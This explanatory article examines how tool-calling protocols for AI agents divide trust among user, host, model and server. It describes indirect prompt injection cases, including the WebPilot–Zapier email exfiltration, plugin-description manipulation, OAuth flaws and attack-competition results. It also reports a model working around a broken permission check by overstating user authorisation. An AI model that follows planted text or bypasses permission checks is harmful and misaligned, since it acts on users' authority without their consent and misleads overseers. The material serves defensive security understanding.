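# How tool-calling protocols for AI agents allocate trust between client, model and server

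## What a tool call is and who has to trust whom

A tool call is a language model's request for other software to do something the model cannot do by writing text, such as searching the web, reading a file, sending an email or changing a database record. An AI agent is an application that lets a model make tool calls one after another and read each result before it proposes the next step. A tool-calling protocol is a set of rules for describing tools to the model, requesting that a tool run, and returning the result.

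Developers have built such protocols in three main ways. With a function-calling API, the developer of an application writes the tools and sends their descriptions to the model with each request. A plugin platform, such as the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT, lets outside companies offer tools that the platform reviews. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024, lets any compatible application connect to any compatible server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

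Tool calls complicate security because they can involve four separate parties: the user who asks for the task, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. Each has to trust the others for something.

### The parties

The user is the person with a task. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, calls the model and enforces permissions. In the Model Context Protocol, it also decides which connections to allow. Inside the host, each client handles the connection to a single server, the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. A server can run on the user's machine or on someone else's.

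The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to the remote server of Sentry, a software company, and a second when it then connects to a local server that reads files. People often call the host and its clients together the "client", since the user sees only one program. In a plain function-calling application, there may be no separate server, and the developer's own code does the server's work.

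The model reads the conversation and proposes tool calls. It usually runs on computers operated by the company that trained it or by a cloud provider, which may have no connection to whoever made the host or the servers.

The remaining parties are the outside authors, who write the web pages, emails, bug reports and documents that tools fetch. They have no agreement with any of the other parties, but their text still reaches the model. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read and where any stranger can leave text.

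### One request from start to finish

For example, an assistant might have two tools, one for web search and one for mail. The user types in the address of a friend, Maria, and asks the assistant to find out when the city library opens on Saturday and email her the hours.

Before the model sees the request, the host gathers the tool definitions. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The search tool takes a query, and the mail tool takes a recipient, a subject and a body. The description is the model's main guide to when to use a tool, and Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each. These definitions become part of the text the model reads. Anthropic's service combines the definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own prompt into one system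 prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of a conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* similarly describes functions as "injected into the system message". An MCP host first has to fetch the definitions from every connected server and merge them into one list.

**Proposing the call.** The model reads all this and produces a structured block containing the name of the search tool and a query about the library's Saturday hours. The search has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

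**Checking the call.** The host can confirm that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. It can also compare the call with a policy, or pause and ask the user to approve it (a consent prompt). The host's developer decides which of these checks to include. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools the model can reach, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A schema can reject a recipient that is not an email address, but it can't check whether that recipient should receive the message. A search for library hours carries little risk, so the host lets the call through.

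The client passes the call to the server, which queries a search engine. Some tools run on the model provider's infrastructure instead. Anthropic runs its own web search tool this way, so the developer's application usually receives notice of a search only after it has happened.

**Returning the result.** The host adds the tool result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the result goes in a message with the role "user", the same role used for what the person typed, with a label that marks it as a tool result. The model reads the opening hours and proposes a second call, this time to the mail tool, with Maria's address and a short text. The host checks this call too. This check matters more than the first because a sent email can't be recalled, so a careful host shows the user the recipient and the text before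 the email is sent. The mail server sends the message and returns a confirmation, the model writes a closing sentence to the user, and the loop ends.

Before it proposed the email, the model had read text from at least three sources: the developers who wrote the tool definitions, the user, and whoever maintains the web page with the library's hours. Any of them could have affected what the email contained and where it went.

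### One stream of text

The host's software keeps those sources in separate fields, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text), with markers that show where each role's text begins. Developers intend the markers to show how much authority each text has, so that the model treats a tool result as information and never as a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer a text's role largely from its style, even when the marker indicates a different role.

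*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* warns against expecting the kind of fix for language models that databases have for SQL injection. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types something into a web form that the database then executes as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine never executes it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which passages are data, and both reduce the risk. In his view, neither creates a boundary between data and instructions, and there may never be a complete fix.

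Anyone who can get text into the stream can influence the next call. That includes whoever writes the tool definitions, because the model has to read them to work at all. An attack called tool poisoning exploits this. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers on agent security, traces a wide range of attacks to the mismatch between an agent's fixed permissions and its trustworthiness, which goes up and down as it runs. The library assistant, for example, has the same right to send mail after reading a stranger's web page as it had before.

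### Indirect prompt injection

The main attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves material from elsewhere, an attacker need only leave instructions where the application is likely to fetch them. They demonstrated this against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the library example, the planted instructions would be a passage on the web page addressed to the assistant instead of to people looking for opening hours.

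The idea has since been used outside research. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Mellafe Zuvic writes that this kind of attacker "controls content, not code". They can only influence what the model proposes next, and cannot alter the host, the tools or the policy. How much harm that does depends on which tools are connected. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A misled assistant that can only search will probably give a bad answer or, at worst, put something private into a query, while one that can also send mail could write to anyone in the user's name.

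### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the underlying mistake, using a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

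Nobody had broken in, and the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's account, it became wrong when the company added the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. If customers must supply a capability and not just a file name, they cannot make the compiler write to the billing file, because they have no capability for it.

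The library assistant is in the compiler's position. It has access to the user's mailbox and reads text written by strangers. If a stranger's text prompts a call, the call runs on the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask of any call "whose authority is exercised", because knowing which credential the agent used is not enough to answer that question.

Hardy's case was easier in that the compiler's programmers knew, at each point in the code, whose authority they meant to use, and lacked only a way to express it. A model has no such points, because it produces each proposal from all the text at once. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and recommends ordinary, predictable code that limits what a confused one can do. He also likes a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some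 party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but applied strictly it would block the email to Maria, since the assistant reads a stranger's page before it writes to her. A host could relax the rule to allow mail, but only to addresses the user has typed.

Writers on agents use the term "confused deputy" in different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits it to cases where a logged-in user asks for something that the agent is allowed to see but the user is not, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. This is closer to Hardy's story, in which the compiler's own customer caused the damage. David C and Mellafe Zuvic also apply the term to attacks by outsiders who plant text for the agent to read. A server can stop the curious employee by checking that employee's own permissions, but the same check does not stop an attack through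 planted text, because the user whose permissions the server checks is entitled to send the mail.

### Honest, competent and hard to mislead

Trusting a party can mean expecting it not to deceive, to do its job properly, or not to be manipulated by other people's text. A party can meet one of these expectations and fail another. A search server that returns a web page word for word is honest and competent, but it also delivers any hostile text on the page, which a model trained to be helpful may then follow. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a model that "honestly but mistakenly believes it is authorized" to delete a database. In such a case, only the person who planted the text is dishonest, so a background check on the server's maker would have found nothing. Competence can also fail with no attacker present. The survey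 mentions a model that invents a tool's parameters and so sends private data to a public log.

| Party | What others rely on it for | How it can fail without dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Showing the user the real call and enforcing a refusal | It checks the form of a call and ignores the values |
| Server | Running the call as described and returning the true result | It passes on hostile text inside a true result |
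| Model | Proposing calls that serve the user's request | It follows planted text, or gets an argument wrong |
| User | Reading consent prompts before approving | Habit or haste |

Models vary widely in how well they resist being misled. Mellafe Zuvic reports a sandbox test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, the kind a business might choose for high-volume traffic, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603. The mean for the 15 flagship models was 0.189, though both groups had high outliers. These figures come from a single test design and count attempts, not actual breaches. Still, the flagship mean is nearly one trial in five, which is too many for a host to rely on the model alone when the tool can move money.

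### Four questions

The same four questions can be put to any tool-calling arrangement, and to any failure of one.

1. *Who writes the tool definition?* The model reads definitions alongside its standing instructions, so their author has some influence over every conversation in which they are loaded, including those where the model never calls the tool. For the library assistant the author might be the host's own developer or a stranger whose server the user connected last week.

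2. *Who chooses the call?* Usually the model does. The Model Context Protocol describes its tools as "model-controlled". The host can narrow the choice, and OpenAI, for instance, lets developers restrict the model to a subset of its tools or forbid calls altogether.

3. *Whose authority does the call run on?* The email to Maria goes out from the user's account. The search may run on a key that belongs to the developer. Some servers have credentials of their own that reach further than the user's, which is how the employee in the salary example gets an answer.

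4. *Who is supposed to notice if the model has been misled?* It could be the user at a consent prompt, a policy in the host, an access check at the server, or a reviewer who examined the tool months earlier. It cannot be the model alone, since the model is what has gone wrong. In the library example, a user who reads the prompt would see a stranger's address in place of Maria's. If the planted text had only changed the opening hours, probably nobody would notice until Maria found the door locked.

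## Function-calling APIs, where the developer answers for every tool

With a function-calling API, the developer who writes the tool definitions also writes the code that carries out the calls. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such APIs, which work in nearly the same way.

The loop is the same one the library assistant followed, with the developer's application acting as both host and server. A call the model proposes is only data in the developer's program until the application runs it. The developer can run the call, change it, show it to the user or drop it. The developer also decides what to send back to the model, which can be a result or an error message.

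### A definition and a call

Suppose the developer of the library assistant replaces the open web search with a tool that looks up hours in the library's own timetable. In OpenAI's format the definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_opening_hours",
  "description": "Returns the opening hours of a city library branch on a given weekday. Does not cover public holidays.",
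  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "branch": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the branch, e.g. Central"
      },
      "day": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["mon", "tue", "wed", "thu", "fri", "sat", "sun"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["branch", "day"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

When the user asks about Saturday, the model returns a block such as this one:

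```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_001",
  "name": "get_opening_hours",
  "arguments": "{\"branch\": \"Central\", \"day\": \"sat\"}"
}
```

The application reads the arguments, looks up the hours and returns them with the same `call_id`, so the model can match the result to its call. Anthropic's format has the same parts under different field names. One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes it will.

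### What strict checking guarantees

The last line of the definition turns on strict mode, in which OpenAI promises that the arguments will match the schema, provided that the schema marks every field as required and forbids extra ones. Otherwise, matching is only best-effort. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* shows the same setting for Claude.

OpenAI recommends strict mode for every function, but the default depends on the interface. The Chat Completions interface leaves it off. The Responses interface, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calls, tries to convert each schema to the strict form and falls back to best effort if it can't. The response then shows `strict: false`, which a developer could easily miss.

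In the library example, strict mode ensures that `day` is one of seven values and that no third argument appears. It can't ensure that the user asked about Saturday, or that a branch called Central exists. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes how an argument can be wrong with no attacker involved. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude might fill in New York, which satisfies the schema because it is a string. Sonnet models are more prone to this than Opus models, which usually ask for the location.

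Some tools have almost no input format to check. OpenAI's custom tools accept free text, and the sample tool in its guide accepts any Python code. A developer can restrict the text with a formal grammar, but a program that follows the grammar can still delete the wrong files.

A schema can enforce a little policy when the developer knows the right values in advance. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments their code already has. Its example is a refund tool with no field for the order number, because the application knows which order the user selected. OpenAI presents this as reliability advice, but it also improves security, since planted text can't change an argument the model doesn't supply.

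A list of permitted values has a similar effect. The developer sends the tool definitions again with each request, so the recipient field in the library assistant's mail tool could accept only addresses the user has typed. Strict mode would then rule out any other address before the call reached the application. The body of the email would remain unrestricted, because nobody can list every acceptable message in advance.

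Everything else depends on the developer's own code, and the official samples do little to prompt a check. One handler in OpenAI's guide raises an error if it doesn't recognize the function's name, but it sends email to whatever address the call contains. A few more lines would add a policy to this teaching sample, but the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined have the same gap and are meant for real use. Anthropic also supplies a tool runner, which executes the developer's tools and returns the results automatically. A developer who uses it no longer writes the step where a check would most obviously go, and would have to put the check inside the tool.

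### How providers rank the sources of instructions

Providers also try to make the model harder to mislead by training it to give some parts of its input more weight than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) proposes that a model rank the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and tool results third, and disregard lower-ranked text that conflicts with anything ranked higher.

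OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, expands the idea into a longer list. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and guidelines that context can override. Tool results, quoted text, images and file attachments come last and have no authority. If a tool result contains an instruction, the model should treat it "as information rather than instructions to follow".

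If models never followed instructions in tool results, many agents would be useless. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's README file, which reaches the model as a tool result. OpenAI therefore allows users to delegate authority to a tool result implicitly, and leaves the model to judge when they have done so. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly what it assumed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this as a clarification made in October 2025. The entries for the later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to the treatment of tool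 results.

The exception is sensible, but it means that the ranking can't settle the hardest cases. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an intruder has altered the page to tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication. Because the user did delegate authority to that page, the model has to judge whether the instruction is plausible, which is much harder than checking where it came from. The model is supposed to notice that no IT department would ask for this, and to check with the user first.

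The developer's application also assigns each message a role, which the model can't verify. If the developer's code pastes an incoming email into the user's message without marking it as a quotation, any instruction in the email has the same authority as the user's own. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put such material in a block reserved for untrusted text or, failing that, in a structured format such as JSON.

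Tool definitions rank much higher than tool results because they appear in a system or developer message, and an instruction takes the rank of the message it appears in. This causes no trouble as long as the developer wrote the definitions, but a definition written by an outsider gets a rank meant for trusted parties. Later tests with MCP tool definitions have examined this problem.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should behave, similarly treats instructions in a document or search result as information for Claude to consider. Claude should take directions only from Anthropic, the developer and the user. Anthropic's format delivers tool results under the user's role, so Claude depends on the label inside the message to distinguish them from what the user wrote.

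### How well models keep to the ranking

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec, which includes the ranking, as a target rather than a description of what its models reliably do. The target is usually set zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. Two of the reasons OpenAI gives for the gap are that training can't cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

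AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early standard test of the problem. It gives an agent a task from a user and plants a competing task in the material that the tools return. Software then checks which actions the agent took. An automated attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used AgentDojo for a contest among human attackers, in which an attack counted only if the agent completed the user's task as well. That is closer to what a competent attacker would want, because a user who gets the expected answer has little reason to investigate.

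A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful to a developer as a test each year, because models improve and attackers change their methods. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their attempts to each defence, have beaten many published defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero. Researchers have therefore turned to open competitions with prize money.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 5.7% when the attacker addressed the model directly and 27.1% when the attack came through third-party material. For prohibited actions, as opposed to leaks or forbidden content, the average was 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for attacks through third-party material.

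These averages can't be simple shares of all attempts, because 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only about 3.4%. They are more useful for comparing the two routes than for estimating the odds that any one attack succeeds. The organisers also ran a selected set of the attacks repeatedly against the models, and within ten tries the success rate was close to 100% for most of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested only indirect prompt injections. It had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 coding and 8 operating a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled a fixed part of a single outside source, such as an email or a web page, and tried to cause a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so that the agent's final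 answer gave the user no sign of it. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on ordinary tool use succeeded more often (4.8%) than those on coding agents (2.5%). A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. A developer choosing a model for an agent would learn more from the model's injection results than from its place on a general leaderboard.

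The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew the exact call they were trying to cause, advantages that a stranger planting text on a web page normally lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the rates count only attacks that stayed hidden, so they understate how often the models carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the test of concealment.

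Even a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 8.5%, the attacker would have better than even odds by the eighth attempt. At 0.5%, it would take 139 attempts, which is still easy for anyone who can send email automatically. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, so its resistance depended heavily on the task.

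Successful attacks also carried over between models. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Switching to another provider's model is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who has already succeeded against the strongest one.

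The models in that competition are now about a year old, and later ones do better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic reported the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which hosted the 2026 competition. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

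According to the same commentary, a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify. A model that accepts such a claim can give low-ranked text the authority of higher-ranked instructions. The commentary also describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a broken permission check to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Developers should therefore make sure that a failed check stops the call, since the model may otherwise try to work around it.

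The difference between direct and indirect attacks has also persisted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom succeeded directly through chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content. A developer who tests an agent only by typing hostile messages into it will probably overestimate its resistance.

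No single number describes how far a model can be trusted to keep the ranking. Mellafe Zuvic's sandbox test produced much higher failure rates than the 2026 competition, but it counted every attempt at the unauthorised action, while the competition counted only attacks that worked and, in most scenarios, also stayed hidden. The two results are compatible, and in both, even the better models failed often enough that a developer with a mail or payment tool needs a check outside the model.

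### When the provider runs the tool

In the cases so far, every action the model proposes goes through the developer's code. Both companies also offer tools that bypass that code. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. (Here "client" and "server" refer to where the code runs, not to the parts of an MCP connection.) The server tools include web search, fetching whole web pages, and running code in an isolated container.

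Anthropic designed some client tools, such as a command shell and a text editor. It publishes their schemas and trains Claude to use the tools, but the developer's application still runs each call.

| Kind of tool | Who writes the definition | Who runs the call | Where the developer can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own function | Developer | Developer's application | Before each call |
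| Shell or text editor with Anthropic's schema | Anthropic | Developer's application | Before each call |
| Web search, page fetching or code execution | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly by leaving the tool out of the request |
| Tool on an outside MCP server, reached through the provider | The server's operator | The server's operator | By leaving the server or tool out, or through an approval setting |

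The provider maintains the tools it runs, and code that runs in Anthropic's container can't touch the developer's own machines. But the developer usually can't inspect a call to a provider-run tool before it runs.

This matters even for tools that only read. OpenAI lists web requests that contain sensitive user data among the side effects a model should avoid, because a page's address can carry information. In its example, a user asking about a tax credit has given the assistant their income and social security number, and a web page suggests checking eligibility through a link that includes both. Opening the link would send the numbers to whoever runs that site. A developer whose own code fetches pages can check the address for such data first, but a developer who lets the provider fetch them relies on the model's judgement and any filters the provider applies.

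The largest change comes when the provider connects to outside servers. Anthropic offers a connector that reaches remote MCP servers without a separate MCP client, because Anthropic's service handles the connection. The developer names a server, and the server supplies the tool definitions. The model then receives text that neither the developer nor the provider wrote, in a place where trusted instructions normally appear.

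OpenAI added a similar feature in May 2025. By default, its API asked the developer's application for approval before sending data to an outside server, and developers could turn these requests off for a whole server or for selected tools. OpenAI warned in its documentation that a malicious server could extract sensitive data from the model's context and that a server's tools could change unexpectedly. It recommended using servers hosted by the companies whose services they connect to. The approval request restores the pause in ordinary function calling, but the application doesn't have to show the request to a person, and the pause offers no protection if the application approves every request automatically.

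### The four questions

The developer writes the tool definitions, except for tools that the provider has designed. Third parties can supply definitions only if the developer connects a remote server. In plain function calling, a hostile definition would mean that the developer was dishonest or had lost control of the code, and either would be a serious problem even without a model.

The model chooses which tools to call from those in the request. By default, it also decides whether to call any and how many calls to make in one turn. Both companies let developers limit it to one call at a time, which makes checking easier because the application can examine each call before the model proposes the next.

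A call to one of the developer's own functions runs with whatever authority the developer's code uses, which may be a company-wide key or the account of the person typing. The model can't determine which one applies. OpenAI notes that, in an API application, the assistant can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. If an employee asks for everyone's salaries, only the developer's code can establish who is asking and what that person may see.

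The developer's code is supposed to check each proposed call before running it, in case the model has been misled. If the code runs every well-formed call, the task falls to the user, who usually sees only the final answer. Dziemian and colleagues point out that many agents also display a history of their tool calls, but that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message leads it to mark the notice of a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user could miss the deadline without learning why.

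## ChatGPT plugins and apps, where the platform vets the tools

In function calling, one developer does work that a plugin platform divides between two parties. An outside company writes the tool definitions and runs the calls on its server, while the platform operates the host and the model and decides which tools to list. OpenAI introduced plugins in ChatGPT in March 2023, closed them to new use a year later, and now offers a new kind that uses MCP.

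### How a plugin worked

The author of a plugin supplied two files. One was an API specification, which listed the operations ChatGPT could request, with a summary of each and a description of the data it needed. The other was a manifest, which introduced the plugin as a whole. If the city library had offered a plugin, its manifest might have looked like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
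  "name_for_model": "city_library",
  "name_for_human": "City Library",
  "description_for_model": "Look up opening hours and reserve books at city library branches.",
  "description_for_human": "Check opening hours and reserve books.",
  "auth": { "type": "oauth" },
  "api": { "type": "openapi", "url": "address of the API specification" }
}
```

The two descriptions had different readers. The user saw the one for humans, and the model read the other.

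Once the user had enabled the plugin, ChatGPT placed the plugin's description for the model and the list of operations in the model's context. A request then followed the same loop as in function calling, except that the call went to the library's own server. ChatGPT could also include details in the call that the user hadn't typed, such as their country and state.

To reserve a book, the plugin would also need access to the user's library account. Plugins could get this access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's site to sign in and approve the connection. The site then returned a code, which ChatGPT used to reach the user's account.

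*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how responsibility for ChatGPT plugins was divided. The plugin developer built, updated and hosted the plugin. OpenAI reviewed it, listed it in the store and started it when a conversation needed it. The user chose which plugins to install. A developer who uses function calling can read the code behind every tool, but a ChatGPT user had to trust the plugin developer's server and OpenAI's review. The plugin developer also had to trust ChatGPT, because its requests carried the user's authority whether or not the user had wanted them made.

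OpenAI required plugins to encrypt their traffic and to ask for confirmation before requests that might change a user's data. It limited each plugin to its own root domain and gave developers only short-lived identifiers for users. According to Iqbal and colleagues, one person reviewed all the published plugins.

Plugin authors could also change part of a tool's definition after OpenAI had reviewed it. *Process for updating plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's rule on updates. Authors had to resubmit a plugin if they changed its manifest, but ChatGPT fetched the latest API specification with each request, so changes to the specification reached users immediately. The model also read the summaries in the specification, so editing them changed part of the tool definition.

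### What the plugins in the store could do

Iqbal and colleagues listed the ways users, plugins and the platform could attack one another. They started with known attacks on phones, websites and smart-home devices, kept those that each party would be able to carry out in ChatGPT, and added new ones that arose from the use of natural language. They grouped the attacks by the parties involved (plugin and user, plugin and platform, or two plugins) and then by the attacker's goal.

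They then compared the list with 268 plugins in the store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They read the manifests and API specifications, installed any plugin that looked capable of an attack, and used it in ChatGPT. They revised the list when a plugin revealed a new possible attack or showed that a listed one wouldn't work. They did not attack anyone, and chose not to submit a hostile plugin to test OpenAI's review because real users might have installed it.

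The resulting counts cover plugins with a risky capability, which could come from a bug or careless design as well as from malice. Thirty-seven plugins could manipulate users, 35 could collect too much of their data, and 27 had features that someone could use to take over an account. Fourteen could capture all requests on a topic, and 12 could capture requests meant for another plugin. Six could take control of the ChatGPT session itself.

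Several of the examples depend on the wording of plugin descriptions. Expedia's description included an instruction to use its plugin for every travel question. When the researchers installed it alongside two other travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. In another test, they asked to shop through Tira, a beauty retailer with its own plugin, and ChatGPT used a third party's plugin, Jio, instead.

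The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply in English. With the plugin enabled but unused, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English. The instruction was probably innocent, since the author may only have been thinking of English listings. But it affected conversations unrelated to the plugin, and a hostile author could have used the same field.

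Other plugins were risky because of the functions they advertised. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents, so it received their contents, which included login details in the researchers' test. ChatSSHPlug managed remote computers and asked users for their passwords or private keys. A reviewer who checked only whether the descriptions were accurate could have approved both.

OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. This was reasonable in a narrow sense, since most of the issues did not involve breaking into ChatGPT. Iqbal and colleagues answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. At least one plugin maker told them that it had also reported its problem to OpenAI, and that OpenAI, the only company that could fix it, had not fixed it.

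### When a web page triggers another plugin

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that two plugins could be dangerous together even if neither was malicious (Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*). One plugin, WebPilot, read web pages. The other, from the automation company Zapier, could access the user's email and many other services. Text on a page that WebPilot fetched caused ChatGPT to read the user's latest email through Zapier and send a summary to an outside site. Willison (2023) called it the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection being used to steal private data through ChatGPT plugins.

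The attack exploited the assumption that a request from ChatGPT expressed the user's wishes. ChatGPT was the confused deputy, using mailbox access that the user had granted. Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after a web attack in which a page makes a visitor's browser send requests with the visitor's authority.

Zapier fixed the problem by requiring the user to confirm the action and checking that the confirmation came from the user. Without that check, the planted text could have included an instruction for ChatGPT to follow the confirmation link. The fix protected only Zapier's users. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to prevent plugins from triggering one another by default and to show users which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive.

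OpenAI added a store rule against plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing it. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, which suggested they could act for users or see private data. Rehberger tried a few of these and found more plugins with the same weakness, including one called Chat with Code.

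A Reddit user who had Chat with Code enabled later reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being asked. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI removed the plugin within hours of the report reaching the front page of Hacker News. The central store let OpenAI withdraw the plugin for everyone, but the approval process had not kept it out.

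### Mistakes in linking accounts

*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes three flaws in how plugins connected to users' accounts. Salt Labs, the research team at Salt Security, found the flaws in 2023.

| Where the flaw was | What the software wrongly assumed | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's installation process | Whoever returned with an approval code had started the installation | Install a hostile plugin on the account of anyone who clicked a link, and receive that person's messages | Tie each installation to a random value that outsiders can't guess |
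| PluginLab, a framework for building plugins | Whoever requested a user's code was that user | Take over the user's account with a plugin, without any action by the user | Verify who is making the request |
| The login pages of several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI | The return address in a login request was safe | Receive the code of anyone who clicked a link | Accept only the exact return address for that plugin |

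ChatGPT already used a value to tie installations to users, but it wasn't random. Some plugins checked only the domain of the return address. Because all plugins returned their codes to the same ChatGPT domain, that check couldn't be used to distinguish one plugin from another.

PluginLab's mistake affected dozens of plugins. One was AskTheCode, which stores users' GitHub credentials so it can answer questions about their repositories. Anyone who took over an AskTheCode account could read the victim's private code.

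Salt Security sells protection for this kind of software, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the findings. But the companies fixed the flaws before Carmel published, and Salt Security (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

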